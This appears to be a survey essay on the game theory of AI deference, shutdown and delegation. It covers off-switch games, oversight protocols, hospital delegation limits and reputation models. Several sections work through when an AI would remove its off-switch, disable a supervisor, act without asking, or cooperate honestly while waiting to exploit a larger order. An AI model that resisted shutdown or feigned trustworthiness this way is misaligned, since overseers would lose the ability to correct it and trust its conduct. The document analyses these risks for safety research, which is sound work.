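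Several such AIs may also behave differently together than each would alone. Suppose two agents each expect their own action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and *β* = 1. Each defers when alone, because 1 is below the threshold of 1.125. But if the results are worth an extra 1 when both act, perhaps because one orders the coffee and the other the cups, then an agent that expects the other to act also expects its own action to be worth 2, so it acts too. Agrawal and colleagues show that agents that each defer alone will also defer together if the values of their actions add up, but that this guarantee can fail if they don't.

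People's mistakes may also not be confined to cases where little is at stake. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so reject the system's advice when it would help them most. If so, their errors depend on how hard a case is, and a hard case can easily be an important one. Himmelreich concludes that people who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI. If the AI's goals were in doubt, that would mean giving up the switch in hard cases, where people might need it most.

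The owner may make choices that look like mistakes but aren't. She may care about both price and how suppliers treat their workers, without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other. If the agent makes her choose between a cheap supplier and a decent one, she may pick the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who has to choose between options she can't rank will look irrational to an AI that assumes she can rank everything. The AI will then overestimate *e* and defer too little. They propose letting people answer that neither option is better, and having the AI represent their preferences with several utilities instead of one. The problem matters because developers commonly train language models on forced choices between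 two answers.

### When the AI knows something she doesn't

The discussion so far has assumed that the owner knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI with exactly her goals may bypass her even if she never makes a mistake.

In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained code that works properly on just one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them, while not running it is worth 0:

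| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash her computer, the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, more than under any other plan.

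She loses nothing by this, since the payoffs are hers too, but the AI now sometimes acts without her permission. The AI could avoid this by telling her what it knows. If it told her which code it had, she could approve only the matching combinations, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general when the AI can pass on everything it has observed. They also prove that an AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows.

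Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or allowing limited communication between them can make the AI defer less often. A small change to their example shows how informing the human can do this. If the 5 is raised to 6 and the person doesn't know her own version, running either code is worthwhile on average, so she approves whatever the AI proposes, and it loses nothing by always asking. If she can look up the version, the average payoff is 1.25 when the AI always asks, but 2 when it runs the older code without asking, because it then asks her only about the code that needs her better judgement. She gets fewer requests than when she was uninformed and approved them all, but her answers now make a difference. How often an AI asks is therefore a poor measure of how much control anyone has over it.

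### Whether the AI is unsure in the right way

Whether the AI defers depends on its beliefs, including its beliefs about the human. In the contract example, an owner who is right 95 percent of the time will still lose her switch if the agent thinks she is right only 60 percent of the time. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI that is uncertain about people's preferences might not defer. One is that the AI might not be certain that it will learn their actual preferences. In the contract example, this has the same effect as a higher *e*, because the owner's answer is worth less to the agent if it suspects that the answer reflects her mood or a misunderstanding.

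Neth's other reason is that the AI might not value learning. The rule that free information never hurts applies to a player who maximises expected utility and expects to revise its beliefs in the standard way. Some other decision rules, such as certain ones that give extra weight to bad outcomes, can lead a player to refuse free information because it might be misleading. Nobody has established that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, so the argument has a gap, though it's hard to say how large.

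Ordinary machine learning can also remove the uncertainty by accident. Benavoli and colleagues add a step at the start of the game: the human gives the AI a set of her past choices, and the AI estimates her utility from them. They simulated 1,000 such games, each with 30 choices that contained random errors. An AI that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while versions that tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes did, even when they calculated the uncertainty only roughly. Even a good estimate would not change this, because a single number can't represent the possibility that *U* is negative. They also find that if asking carries a penalty, an AI without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. Someone who wants to remain in charge therefore has reason not to penalise an AI for its questions.

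Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the payoff is highest when the AI's uncertainty about what its owner wants matches what the evidence supports. More uncertainty than that gives the AI more reason to defer but makes it less useful, and an AI that knows nothing about what its owner wants will propose useless contracts. An AI's usefulness falls faster with extra uncertainty when it has more actions to choose from.

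They also acknowledge that in their model the human's answer is the only source of information about *U*. If the agent could find out for itself, at no cost, whether the contract was good, acting on that information would be worth 2.8, the same as deferring. The agent would then have no positive reason to keep the switch, and if its owner were fallible, it would have a reason not to keep it.

### An AI with ends of its own

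An AI that cares about something other than the human's utility has no reason to consider her opinion of its plans. Being switched off only ends whatever it was getting. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If anything keeps such an AI from removing the switch, it is what the AI would lose by trying.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates this price. The AI earns 1 in every round in which it runs, and its discount factor is *d*. In each round there is a probability *q* that people will switch it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is

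1/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

If the AI removes the switch, it gives up the current round's reward and a further one-off amount *C*, then runs undisturbed for ever, which is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) − *C*. With *d* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.01, leaving the switch alone is worth 50.25 and removing it is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore removes the switch if *C* is less than 48.75, or nearly 49 rounds of reward. The threshold is this high because the 1 percent risk recurs in every round and the AI values future rewards almost as much as present ones.

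Impatience makes a large difference. At *d* = 0.9, with a 10 percent risk of shutdown per round, the AI would give up only about 3.74 in payoff to remove the switch. At *d* = 0.5, with a 50 percent risk, it would leave the switch alone even if removing it meant losing only a round, because that round is worth more to it than the added safety.

Saklakov assumes that removing the switch always succeeds, which inflates the incentive to try. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability *s* and that people shut the AI down for good if it fails. With *d* = 0.99, *q* = 0.01 and no other cost, an attempt is worth 99*s*, which exceeds 50.25 only when *s* is above about 51 percent. An AI that expected to fail half the time would leave the switch alone, but because its reason would be the risk of failure, its behaviour could change as soon as its chances improved.

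Saklakov then lets the human respond. The human can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. If it would gain by fighting, the human foresees this and shuts it down, so no peaceful equilibrium exists. Saklakov concludes the same for an AI that is exactly indifferent, but this does not follow under the usual definition of equilibrium, because an indifferent player gains nothing by deviating.

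A bigger weakness is that *q* stays fixed whatever the human decides. If she trusted the AI and would never switch it off, *q* would be 0. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 100 to the AI, and removing it at most 99. The AI would have no reason to fight, so trust and cooperation would be an equilibrium after all. In this model, the AI removes the switch only because it might be shut down, whereas a credible threat to leave kept the shop's agent honest. The difference is that the shop's agent could not prevent the owner from leaving. Setting *q* to 0 by promising never to use the switch is hardly a solution, though, because the AI would have to believe the promise and the switch would no longer protect anyone.

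### Paying the AI to keep the switch

Developers might instead give the AI a reason of its own to leave the switch in place. Saklakov models an aligned AI this way, with an enormous penalty for removing human control, but it is hard to know how large the penalty has to be. With a 1 percent risk, a penalty of 50 is enough at a discount factor of 0.99, but at 0.999 it would have to be above about 908.

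*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reports the same problem in a small simulated world. A learning system, the "child", gets one reward for its own activities and another for care, and it can disable its supervisor, the "mother". It does so when the reward for care falls below about 0.82 times the reward for its own activities, so a fixed reward for care would fail once those activities became rewarding enough. When the reward for its own activities was high, the child frequently disabled a supervisor who stopped it, in all five runs of each version, but almost never disabled one who corrected it.

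Benavoli and colleagues propose to avoid this by giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority. The AI would rank its options first by whether they comply with the instruction, and would use how well they serve its task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of gain on the lower priority can outweigh a loss on the higher one, so finishing the task could never justify ignoring the instruction, however valuable the task became. The priority applies only once a person has told the AI to shut down, so the AI has no general preference for being off.

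This answers part of a problem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes in *The shutdown problem* (2024). Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or to keep it from being pressed, even when they lose something by doing so. Benavoli and colleagues explain that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will usually prefer the button either pressed or unpressed. Their proposal makes that preference depend on what the human says.

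Absolute priorities cause problems under uncertainty, however. If nothing can compensate for disobeying a shutdown instruction, then a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally missing one outweighs any amount of useful work. An AI that took this literally might spend all its time checking for instructions. Designers would need to set a threshold below which the AI could ignore the risk, but this would bring back some of the trade-offs the priority was meant to rule out. Benavoli and colleagues also note that such preferences are hard to learn from data, so designers would probably have to build the priority into the system.

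### The Oversight Game

An AI at work makes more decisions than people can review. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to this situation by adding a simple layer of control to a trained AI without altering the AI itself. At each step the AI proposes an action and chooses either to play (go ahead) or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses either to trust the AI or to oversee it. The proposed action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case she can approve the action, replace it or shut the AI down. She can't intervene if the AI plays, so her control depends on its willingness to ask.

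Overman and Bayati prove their guarantee for Markov potential games. In a Markov game, what happens next depends only on the current situation and the players' moves. It is a potential game if, whenever either player changes its policy and the other doesn't, that player's expected total payoff changes by the same amount as a single shared quantity, called the potential. Each player's expected total payoff is therefore the potential plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy.

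A second condition is that the human's remainder, which depends on how the AI behaves, never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing in some situation. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption, because it rules out a human who benefits from hearing more questions, apart from any change in the potential. They prove that if both conditions hold and the human's policy stays the same, the AI can't lower the human's expected total by switching from asking to playing in one situation, provided the switch doesn't lower the AI's own expected total.

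The proof starts from the AI's total, which has not fallen, so the potential has not fallen either. The human's total changes by the change in the potential plus the change in her remainder. Neither change is negative, so her total has not fallen.

This result is weaker than it may seem. In a potential game, the change in the human's remainder equals her gain from the switch minus the AI's gain. The ask-burden assumption therefore means that she gains at least as much as the AI whenever it stops asking. It follows immediately that a switch that is good for the AI is good for her. The theorem gives no reason to expect real systems to meet the condition. Overman and Bayati present the two conditions as specifications for designers to meet, which is a fair way to use them.

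The ask-burden assumption fails in the trust game if asking leads to the cooperative outcome and playing leads to exploitation. When the AI switches from asking to playing, it gains 3 and the owner loses 6, but the assumption requires her to gain at least 3. The AI's wish for more freedom is therefore not evidence that more freedom would be good for her.

Overman and Bayati prove weaker guarantees for cases that come close to meeting the conditions. If the two players' totals never differ by more than *δ*, the human gains from a switch whenever the AI gains more than 2*δ*. In the trust game the payoffs after exploitation differ by 9, so the guarantee would cover only gains above 18, and the AI's gain of 3 is too small to qualify. Another guarantee applies when the players share a common reward in each round and also receive private rewards of at most *κ* in either direction. A switch that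 benefits the AI can then reduce the human's total by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *d*). With *κ* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.99, small conflicts of interest could add up over a long game to a loss of as much as 40, where a steady reward of 1 per round would total 100.

The simplest way to meet both conditions exactly is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one that penalises unsafe actions and subtracts a small amount for each question and each act of oversight. They prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can increase the reward by changing only their own policy without making the pair unsafe. The penalty for unsafe actions must also be large enough that players can't gain from unsafe changes.

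Overman and Bayati tested this on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or payment services and the user's instructions leave out something important. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade without saying what to buy or how much. Two copies of a language model, one playing the AI and the other the human, learned separately from the shared reward and were then tested on 30 scenarios held out of training. Averaged over ten runs, the AI asked in 99.4 percent of the risky situations and 3.9 percent of the safe ones. The simulated human oversaw 99.8 percent of the risky situations and 2.7 percent of the safe ones.

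These are good results for the problem of deciding where to spend limited attention. But a program played the human, and both players received the same reward, so the AI could never gain at the human's expense.

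## An AI whose goals are unknown

The shop owner can't assume that an agent she has just installed shares her goals. It may be aligned and buy what the shop needs, or misaligned and take the commission, and she has to decide whether to trust it before she finds out which. In the simplest version of this problem, she decides once, with no later orders and no chance to watch the agent first.

### How sure she has to be

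In the running example, the owner should trust the agent if the probability *p* that it is aligned is at least two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. The odds must at least match the ratio of what she could lose, 4, to what she could gain, 2. If she could lose 1,000, the odds would have to be at least 500 to 1, a probability of 99.8 percent.

More generally, suppose trust brings her *G* if the agent is aligned and costs her *L* if it is misaligned, while exit gives her *w*. She should trust it when

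*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ (*L* + *w*)/(*G* − *w*).

A better outside option raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom. If she could make 1 by ordering the stock herself, the odds would have to be 5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The outside option matters less when the possible loss is large. With a loss of 20, lowering *w* from 0 to −1 reduces the required probability only from 91 to 86 percent. In the running example, the same change reduces it from 67 to 50 percent.

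When *w* is 0, only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so a smaller order doesn't make trust easier to justify. With half an order, she would gain 1 or lose 2, and the odds would still have to be 2 to 1. Small orders helped when she ordered every week because they reduced the agent's temptation to cheat, but here a misaligned agent will exploit her whatever the order's size. Insurance that refunded half of her loss would help, because even odds would then be enough.

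### Why an assurance changes nothing

Suppose *p* is 0.6, so the odds are 1.5 to 1, a little too low for the owner to trust the agent. The agent then tells her that it is trustworthy. This should change her odds only if one type of agent is more likely to say it than the other. If an aligned agent would always say it and a misaligned one would say it half the time, the odds would double to 3 to 1, and she should trust the agent. But a misaligned agent gets 5 if she trusts it and 0 if she exits, so if the statement could change her mind, a misaligned agent would always make it too. The odds therefore stay at 1.5 to 1. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and doesn't bind anyone.

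The argument assumes that the misaligned agent can lie as convincingly as the aligned one tells the truth. A clumsy liar might contradict itself under questioning, and its answers would then give some evidence about its goals. Relying on such contradictions is unwise if the next version of the agent may lie better.

Making the assurance expensive can keep out aligned agents. Suppose the owner considers only agents whose developers pay her a fee in advance. Her trust is worth 2 to an aligned agent and 5 to a misaligned one, so any fee high enough to keep out the misaligned agent also keeps out the aligned one. A deposit that the agent loses if it exploits her works better. It costs an aligned agent nothing. If the deposit is above 3, it also makes a misaligned agent cooperate, as a penalty would.

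Advice about the decision itself can be useful even from a doubtful source. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a person who has some information of her own and an adviser who is truthful with a known probability. She plans for the worst advice she could get if the adviser is not truthful. They find that she should take the advice at face value only if it falls within a certain range, called the trust region, and that the adviser helps her only if the probability of truthfulness is above a threshold.

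### Trusting an agent with part of the job

The owner can also give the agent restricted trust, by letting it order only from suppliers she already knows. An aligned agent then gains her 1.5 instead of 2, because it can't bring her the best new deals. A misaligned agent can still pick the worst supplier on her list, but she then loses 1 instead of 4. Restricted trust is therefore worth 1.5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 2.5*p* − 1, while full trust is worth 6*p* − 4.

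| Probability that the agent is aligned | Exit | Restricted trust | Full trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.25 | −2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.4 |

She should exit if *p* is below 0.4, restrict the agent if *p* is between 0.4 and about 0.86, and trust it fully if *p* is higher. The old threshold of two thirds no longer matters. At *p* = 0.7, full trust is better than exit, but restricted trust is better than both.

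The restriction works because it removes three quarters of the possible loss and only one quarter of the possible gain. A restriction that reduced both by the same fraction, such as halving the order, would leave her with the original all-or-nothing choice.

### Limiting treatments and information

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out which restrictions are best when an institution can't tell whether its AI is aligned. Their main example is a hospital that might let an AI choose patients for a risky treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1 to the hospital, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of each age group benefits. The AI also knows how further data, such as scans or genetic markers, relate to the benefit. It uses this knowledge to maximize the hospital's payoff if it is aligned and to minimize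 it if it is misaligned.

The hospital has two safeguards. It can fix the share of each group that receives treatment and let the AI choose the patients. Auditors can easily check these shares, even if they can't follow the AI's reasoning about any one patient. The hospital can also limit the AI's data so that the AI can't identify patients whose chance of benefiting is below some minimum or above some maximum.

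In one example, a hospital has 90 patients aged 18 to 39, and a treatment would help 40 of them and harm the other 50. Without the AI, the hospital should treat nobody, because treating everybody would harm more patients than it helped. If the hospital gives the AI unlimited data and 40 treatments to allocate, an aligned AI may find exactly the 40 patients who would benefit, for a payoff of 40, while a misaligned one may choose 40 who would be harmed, for −40. With only 20 treatments, the payoffs are 20 and −20. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unlimited data, each unit added to the hospital's best-case payoff lowers its worst-case payoff by one unit. Limiting treatments therefore reduces the hospital's possible loss, but it reduces the possible gain by the same amount.

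Limiting the data does improve them. Suppose the hospital sets a floor of one third and allows 15 treatments. At best, the data then identify 15 patients who all benefit, leaving 75 others, of whom 25 do. An aligned AI treats the 15, for a payoff of 15. A misaligned AI treats 15 of the other 75, but it can't tell which of them will benefit. About five do, so the payoff is −5. The hospital now stands to gain three times as much as it stands to lose.

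Whether it should accept these terms depends on how much weight it gives the worst case. If the worst case has a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8, unlimited data and 40 treatments score −10, excluding the AI scores 0, and the floor of one third with 15 treatments scores 2.5. Fudenberg and Liang show that no other combination scores higher with these weights.

The risk-reward frontier is the set of combinations of best-case and worst-case payoffs where the hospital can't improve one without worsening the other. For these 90 patients, the frontier includes a payoff of 0 in both cases, a best case of 15 with a worst case of −5, and a best case of 40 with a worst case of −40. Raising the best case from 0 to 15 lowers the worst case by 5, and raising it from 15 to 40 lowers the worst case by another 35. A cautious hospital should therefore stop well short of full delegation, though even an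 aligned AI would then leave 25 of the 40 patients untreated.

The hospital sets a floor but no ceiling because the two kinds of information have different uses. An aligned AI needs data that identify patients who will clearly benefit from the treatment. It can do without data that identify patients who will clearly be harmed, since they would go untreated anyway, but a misaligned AI needs those data. In a group where most patients benefit, the hospital would treat everybody by default, and the AI's job is to find the exceptions. The hospital should then let the AI see who will clearly be harmed and limit data on who will clearly benefit, because a misaligned AI would use them to deny those patients treatment.

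### Which decisions to hand over first

As the hospital accepts more downside risk, it should first delegate the groups in which about half the patients benefit, and leave the groups in which nearly everyone or nearly no one benefits until last. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups. The last column follows from their formulas.

| Age group | Share who benefit | The hospital uses the AI if its weight on the worst case is below |
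|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

The order depends on how much protection a floor can give. A floor can't be higher than the share of the whole group that benefits. Among the youngest patients, it can be close to 4/9, so the hospital loses little more than 1/9 for each patient a misaligned AI treats, against a possible gain of 1. Among the over-75s, the floor can't exceed 1/10, and the hospital can lose at least 0.8 for each patient a misaligned AI treats. But the closer a floor is to the group's average, the fewer patients the data can single out for treatment.

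By the same reasoning, the shop owner might first let her agent decide about products she is unsure about stocking. The threshold for acting changes if a wrong decision does more harm than a right one does good. For example, if wrongly treating a patient does three times as much harm as rightly treating one does good, treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of benefit is above 75 percent. The order of handing over decisions then depends on a scaled distance from 75 percent instead of from 50 percent.

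The worst-case figures hold whatever the AI's motive. Within the limits, an AI that wants commissions and doesn't care about patients can't do more damage than one that is trying to hurt them. The weak point is the floor, because the hospital has to know that its data never single out patients whose chance of benefiting is below one third, although by assumption it doesn't know how the data relate to benefit. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such bounds from the data's statistical properties. Until somebody does, the model is more useful for working out what kind of limit to look for than for deciding what limit to set.

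The model has changed a lot between versions. In the September 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang had the AI report how patients' data related to whether they would benefit from treatment, and the hospital then treated everyone whose reported chance of benefiting was at least one half. They show that a misaligned AI can get the hospital to treat only patients who won't benefit. Suppose 40 of 100 patients would benefit, and a test result picks out exactly those 40. The AI can report that none of the 40 would benefit and that two thirds of the other 60 would. Since two thirds of 60 is 40, the report agrees with the hospital's records, and the hospital treats the 60. Their remedy was to give the AI only attributes that single out small groups. If 30 patients in 100 benefit and the AI can single out only 10, it can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 90, because at least 45 of them would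 have to benefit and only 30 patients do.

In April 2026, Fudenberg and Liang replaced the reports with fixed treatment rates. That version already includes the asymmetric limits on data and the order in which groups should be delegated. The June version adds the case of a single group in which 4/9 benefit and an extension to unequal payoffs. It also adds a proof that the hospital does at least as well with fixed rates as with reports, because a misaligned AI can no longer change how many patients receive treatment.

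### Delegating everything, or one kind of problem

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the AI knows everything relevant and that its goals are either the hospital's or the exact opposite. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, allow for anything in between. In their account, the decision to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning which options and problems it has access to. The person may be uncertain about all three.

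Herrmann and colleagues first ask when a person should be willing to delegate every possible problem to an AI agent. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the agent shares her values, she must be ready to adopt its estimates. For example, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least 10, she must expect at least 10 herself. Herrmann and colleagues extend this result to agents whose values may differ from hers. They prove that if she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would have to agree with its ranking of any two options.

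Suppose there are two suppliers, North and South, and the owner would choose North if she knew the agent's beliefs and values, but the agent would choose South. Now consider a problem in which these are the only options, and the choice makes no difference unless the agent has those beliefs and values. If the owner delegates this problem, she gets South, and if she keeps it, she can choose North, so she shouldn't delegate it. She should therefore be willing to delegate every problem only if no such pair of suppliers exists.

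This condition is demanding mainly because "everything" includes problems that somebody could construct just to exploit a disagreement. If the owner and the agent differ by a penny over one pair of suppliers, the condition fails, even though she might lose only that penny. The theorem shows that the agent's greater knowledge isn't enough to justify handing over everything, but it doesn't measure how much she would lose by delegating broadly to an agent that is nearly aligned.

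For a particular kind of problem, much less agreement is enough. In one example, a person thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain, and someone is about to offer her a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent puts the chance at 60 percent when it will rain and at 40 percent when it won't. Delegating the decision to the agent is at least as good for her as deciding herself, whatever the price, and better at prices between 40 and 60 cents. Yet if she learned that the agent's figure was 60 percent, she would pay 90 cents for the bet, and the agent would refuse. As Herrmann and colleagues make explicit in the published version, this is a disagreement about beliefs, so it doesn't show that she can tolerate different values.

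In another of their examples, the agent's values do differ from the person's, and she should keep the decision. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut is worth 0. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. If she delegates, the agent first learns one value that the box doesn't contain. Delegating would be worth 2.33 to her if the agent shared her values. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to the agent than to her, with equal probability, so the agent sometimes opens the box when she would want it shut, or leaves it shut when she would want it opened. Delegating is then worth only 1.92, because the agent's information adds 0.33 to her average but its different values reduce it by 0.42.

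An agent's greater reach can make delegating worthwhile. Suppose she will face one of three boxes at random, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if she opens them. She would leave the last one shut, so she can expect 0.67. An agent with the same beliefs and values can also reach two other boxes, worth 2.5 and 5. If it is equally likely to face any of the five, she can expect 1.9 by delegating. She would still gain if the agent charged her a fee of 1, even though they would then disagree about whether she should pay it. Herrmann and colleagues add that she might even benefit from delegating to an agent that wanted to hurt her, if its worst option was better for her than her own best option.

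But giving the agent more reach can also increase what the owner stands to lose. An agent that can borrow in the shop's name may find better deals than she could, but it may also lose more money than she has. Her list of approved suppliers limits the agent's reach, and it is worth having only while her doubts about the agent's values outweigh the deals she misses.

### Planning for the worst or by probabilities

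An owner who planned only for the worst case would never trust the agent, even if she were 99.99 percent sure that it was aligned. Planning by probabilities avoids this but requires a roughly accurate estimate of *p*. If she puts *p* at 0.7 when the evidence supports only 0.6, she will expect to gain 0.2 from full trust when she should expect to lose 0.4. The problem is worse when more is at stake. With a possible loss of 1,000, her decision depends on whether *p* is above 99.8 percent, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell 99.7 percent from 99.9 by judgement alone.

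She often doesn't need an exact value for *p*. Suppose she knows only that *p* is between 0.5 and 0.8. Full trust is worth between −1 and 0.8, so she can't tell whether it is better than exit. Restricting the agent to known suppliers is worth between 0.25 and 1, and is better than both exit and full trust for every *p* in that range. When *p* is uncertain, looking for a restriction like this is probably a better use of her time than estimating *p* more precisely.

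A weighted average of the best and worst cases, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, lies between the two approaches. In their September version, Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading the weight on the worst case as the probability that the AI is misaligned. On this reading, in the example with 90 patients, even a hospital that thought its AI was hostile with probability 5/8 should let it choose 15 patients. But this result assumes that the data are as informative as the floor allows. If the data are useless, even an aligned AI has to choose its 15 patients at random, and the hospital loses about 1.7 on average. The hospital therefore also needs to estimate how likely the data are to be informative.

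The owner can gather some evidence about *p* in ordinary ways, such as finding out whether the developer earns commissions and whether other shops have had trouble with the same agent. But a thousand shops that use copies of one model provide much less evidence about AI agents in general than a thousand different agents would. She could also learn from her own experience. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a version in which a person repeatedly chooses between deciding for herself and delegating, and keeps track of the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning rule moved towards the better choice, though they warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. She could instead test the agent before using it, but Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, argue that standard tests would fall short for advanced AI systems.

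To get from even odds that the agent is aligned to odds of 500 to 1, the owner needs evidence 500 times as likely to come from an aligned agent as from a misaligned one. A record of honest small orders may fall far short of that, because a misaligned agent might also build one up while it waited for a large order.

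## An AI that gains from being kept in use

A misaligned agent that buys honestly while it waits for a large order gives up a commission on each purchase. Waiting is worthwhile only if the owner keeps using the agent and the later order is valuable enough. An interest in being kept in use can therefore make a misaligned agent behave well for a long time. The same interest can distort what an agent reports about its own abilities.

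### Waiting for a larger order

Suppose the owner may place two orders, and every payoff from the second is *k* times the payoff in the running example. The agent is aligned with probability *p*, and *d* is a misaligned agent's discount factor. If a misaligned agent exploits her on the first order, it gets 5 and she leaves. If it cooperates and she then trusts it with the second order, it gets 2 now and 5*k* later. Waiting is at least as good when

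2 + 5*kd* ≥ 5, or *kd* ≥ 0.6.

If the second order is ten times as large, a discount factor of 0.06 is enough for both types of agent to cooperate on the first order, so an honest first purchase leaves *p* unchanged. The threshold for trust doesn't depend on the size of the order, so she should place the second one only if *p* was at least two thirds to begin with. With *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 10, she gains 2 for certain on the first order. She also gains 2 on average on the second, but with a 30 percent chance of losing 40.

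If *kd* is below 0.6, a misaligned agent exploits her at once, so an honest first purchase proves that the agent is aligned. Suppose the second order is half the size of the first. The first is worth 6*p* − 4 to her on average, and the second adds 1 whenever the agent turns out to be aligned, so the total is 7*p* − 4, which is positive when *p* is above 0.57. Starting with small orders limits her first loss, but a trial is a good test of a misaligned agent's goals only if the agent can't expect to gain much more by waiting.

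The remaining case is *kd* above 0.6 and *p* below two thirds. If a misaligned agent always waited, she would never place the second order, so waiting would gain it nothing. If it never waited, she would fully trust any agent that made an honest first purchase, so a misaligned agent would do better to wait. In equilibrium it therefore waits only some of the time. With *p* = 0.5, it waits half the time, so an honest first purchase raises *p* to exactly two thirds and leaves her indifferent about the second order. She places that order with probability 0.6/*kd*, which makes the misaligned agent indifferent about waiting. The first order now goes well with probability 0.75 and is worth 0.5 to her, so she places it, though she would not have placed it on its own. The first order is worth placing whenever *p* is at least 4/9.

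### Reputation over many orders

The threshold of 4/9 is two thirds squared. If *n* equal orders remain and *d* is at least 0.6, repeating the same reasoning backward from the last order gives a threshold of (2/3)ⁿ. With ten orders to come, the owner should place the first even if she thinks the agent has only a 2 percent chance of being aligned, because a misaligned agent will probably cooperate on that order too. If she puts the chance at 3 percent or more, a misaligned agent is certain to cooperate on it.

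This argument adapts a model from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), in which a chain store faces a series of possible competitors. Each competitor decides whether to enter one of the chain's markets, and the chain can accept this or start a price war that hurts both sides. If everyone knows that the chain loses by fighting, backward induction implies that it never fights. It has no reason to fight the last competitor, because nobody is left to deter, so fighting the one before would deter nobody either, and so on back to the first. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because one would expect the chain to fight early to scare off the rest.

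Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by adding a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain then also fights, to pass for one that enjoys it, until only a few competitors remain. When a competitor gains as much from unopposed entry as it loses from a price war, a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps competitors out while more than ten are still to come. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise argue that a costly price war against an early competitor can be rational because of its effect on later ones.

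A misaligned agent cooperates for the same reason that an ordinary chain fights. Suppose there are ten equal orders and *p* is 0.1. The agent always cooperates on the first four orders, and from the fifth it exploits the owner with some probability. If she exits after that, she stops learning about the agent. Her estimate stays the same while the number of remaining orders falls, so the threshold for trusting it rises above her estimate and she never comes back.

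To get this result, Kreps and Wilson exclude equilibria in which tough behaviour makes observers think the chain is weaker, and the shop version similarly assumes that honest purchases don't make the owner more suspicious. Kreps and Wilson add, crediting Paul Milgrom, that a reputation can matter even if every competitor knows the chain dislikes fighting, provided each is unsure whether the others know. By the same reasoning, a customer who knew that an agent was misaligned might still rely on it while it had other customers to impress.

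### Borrowers in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play a trust game about lending. A lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower then repaid or defaulted, up to eight times in a row. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but each had a small chance of being given payoffs that made repaying more attractive. After many repetitions, play roughly matched the theory, with borrowers repaying early and defaulting more often towards the end. But they repaid for longer and more often than the theory predicts. Camerer and Weigelt calculate that this would be rational if lenders came to the laboratory with a "homemade" belief that there was an extra 17 percent chance the borrower would prefer to repay.

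Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically in a direction the theory does not predict, and homemade beliefs could not explain the difference.

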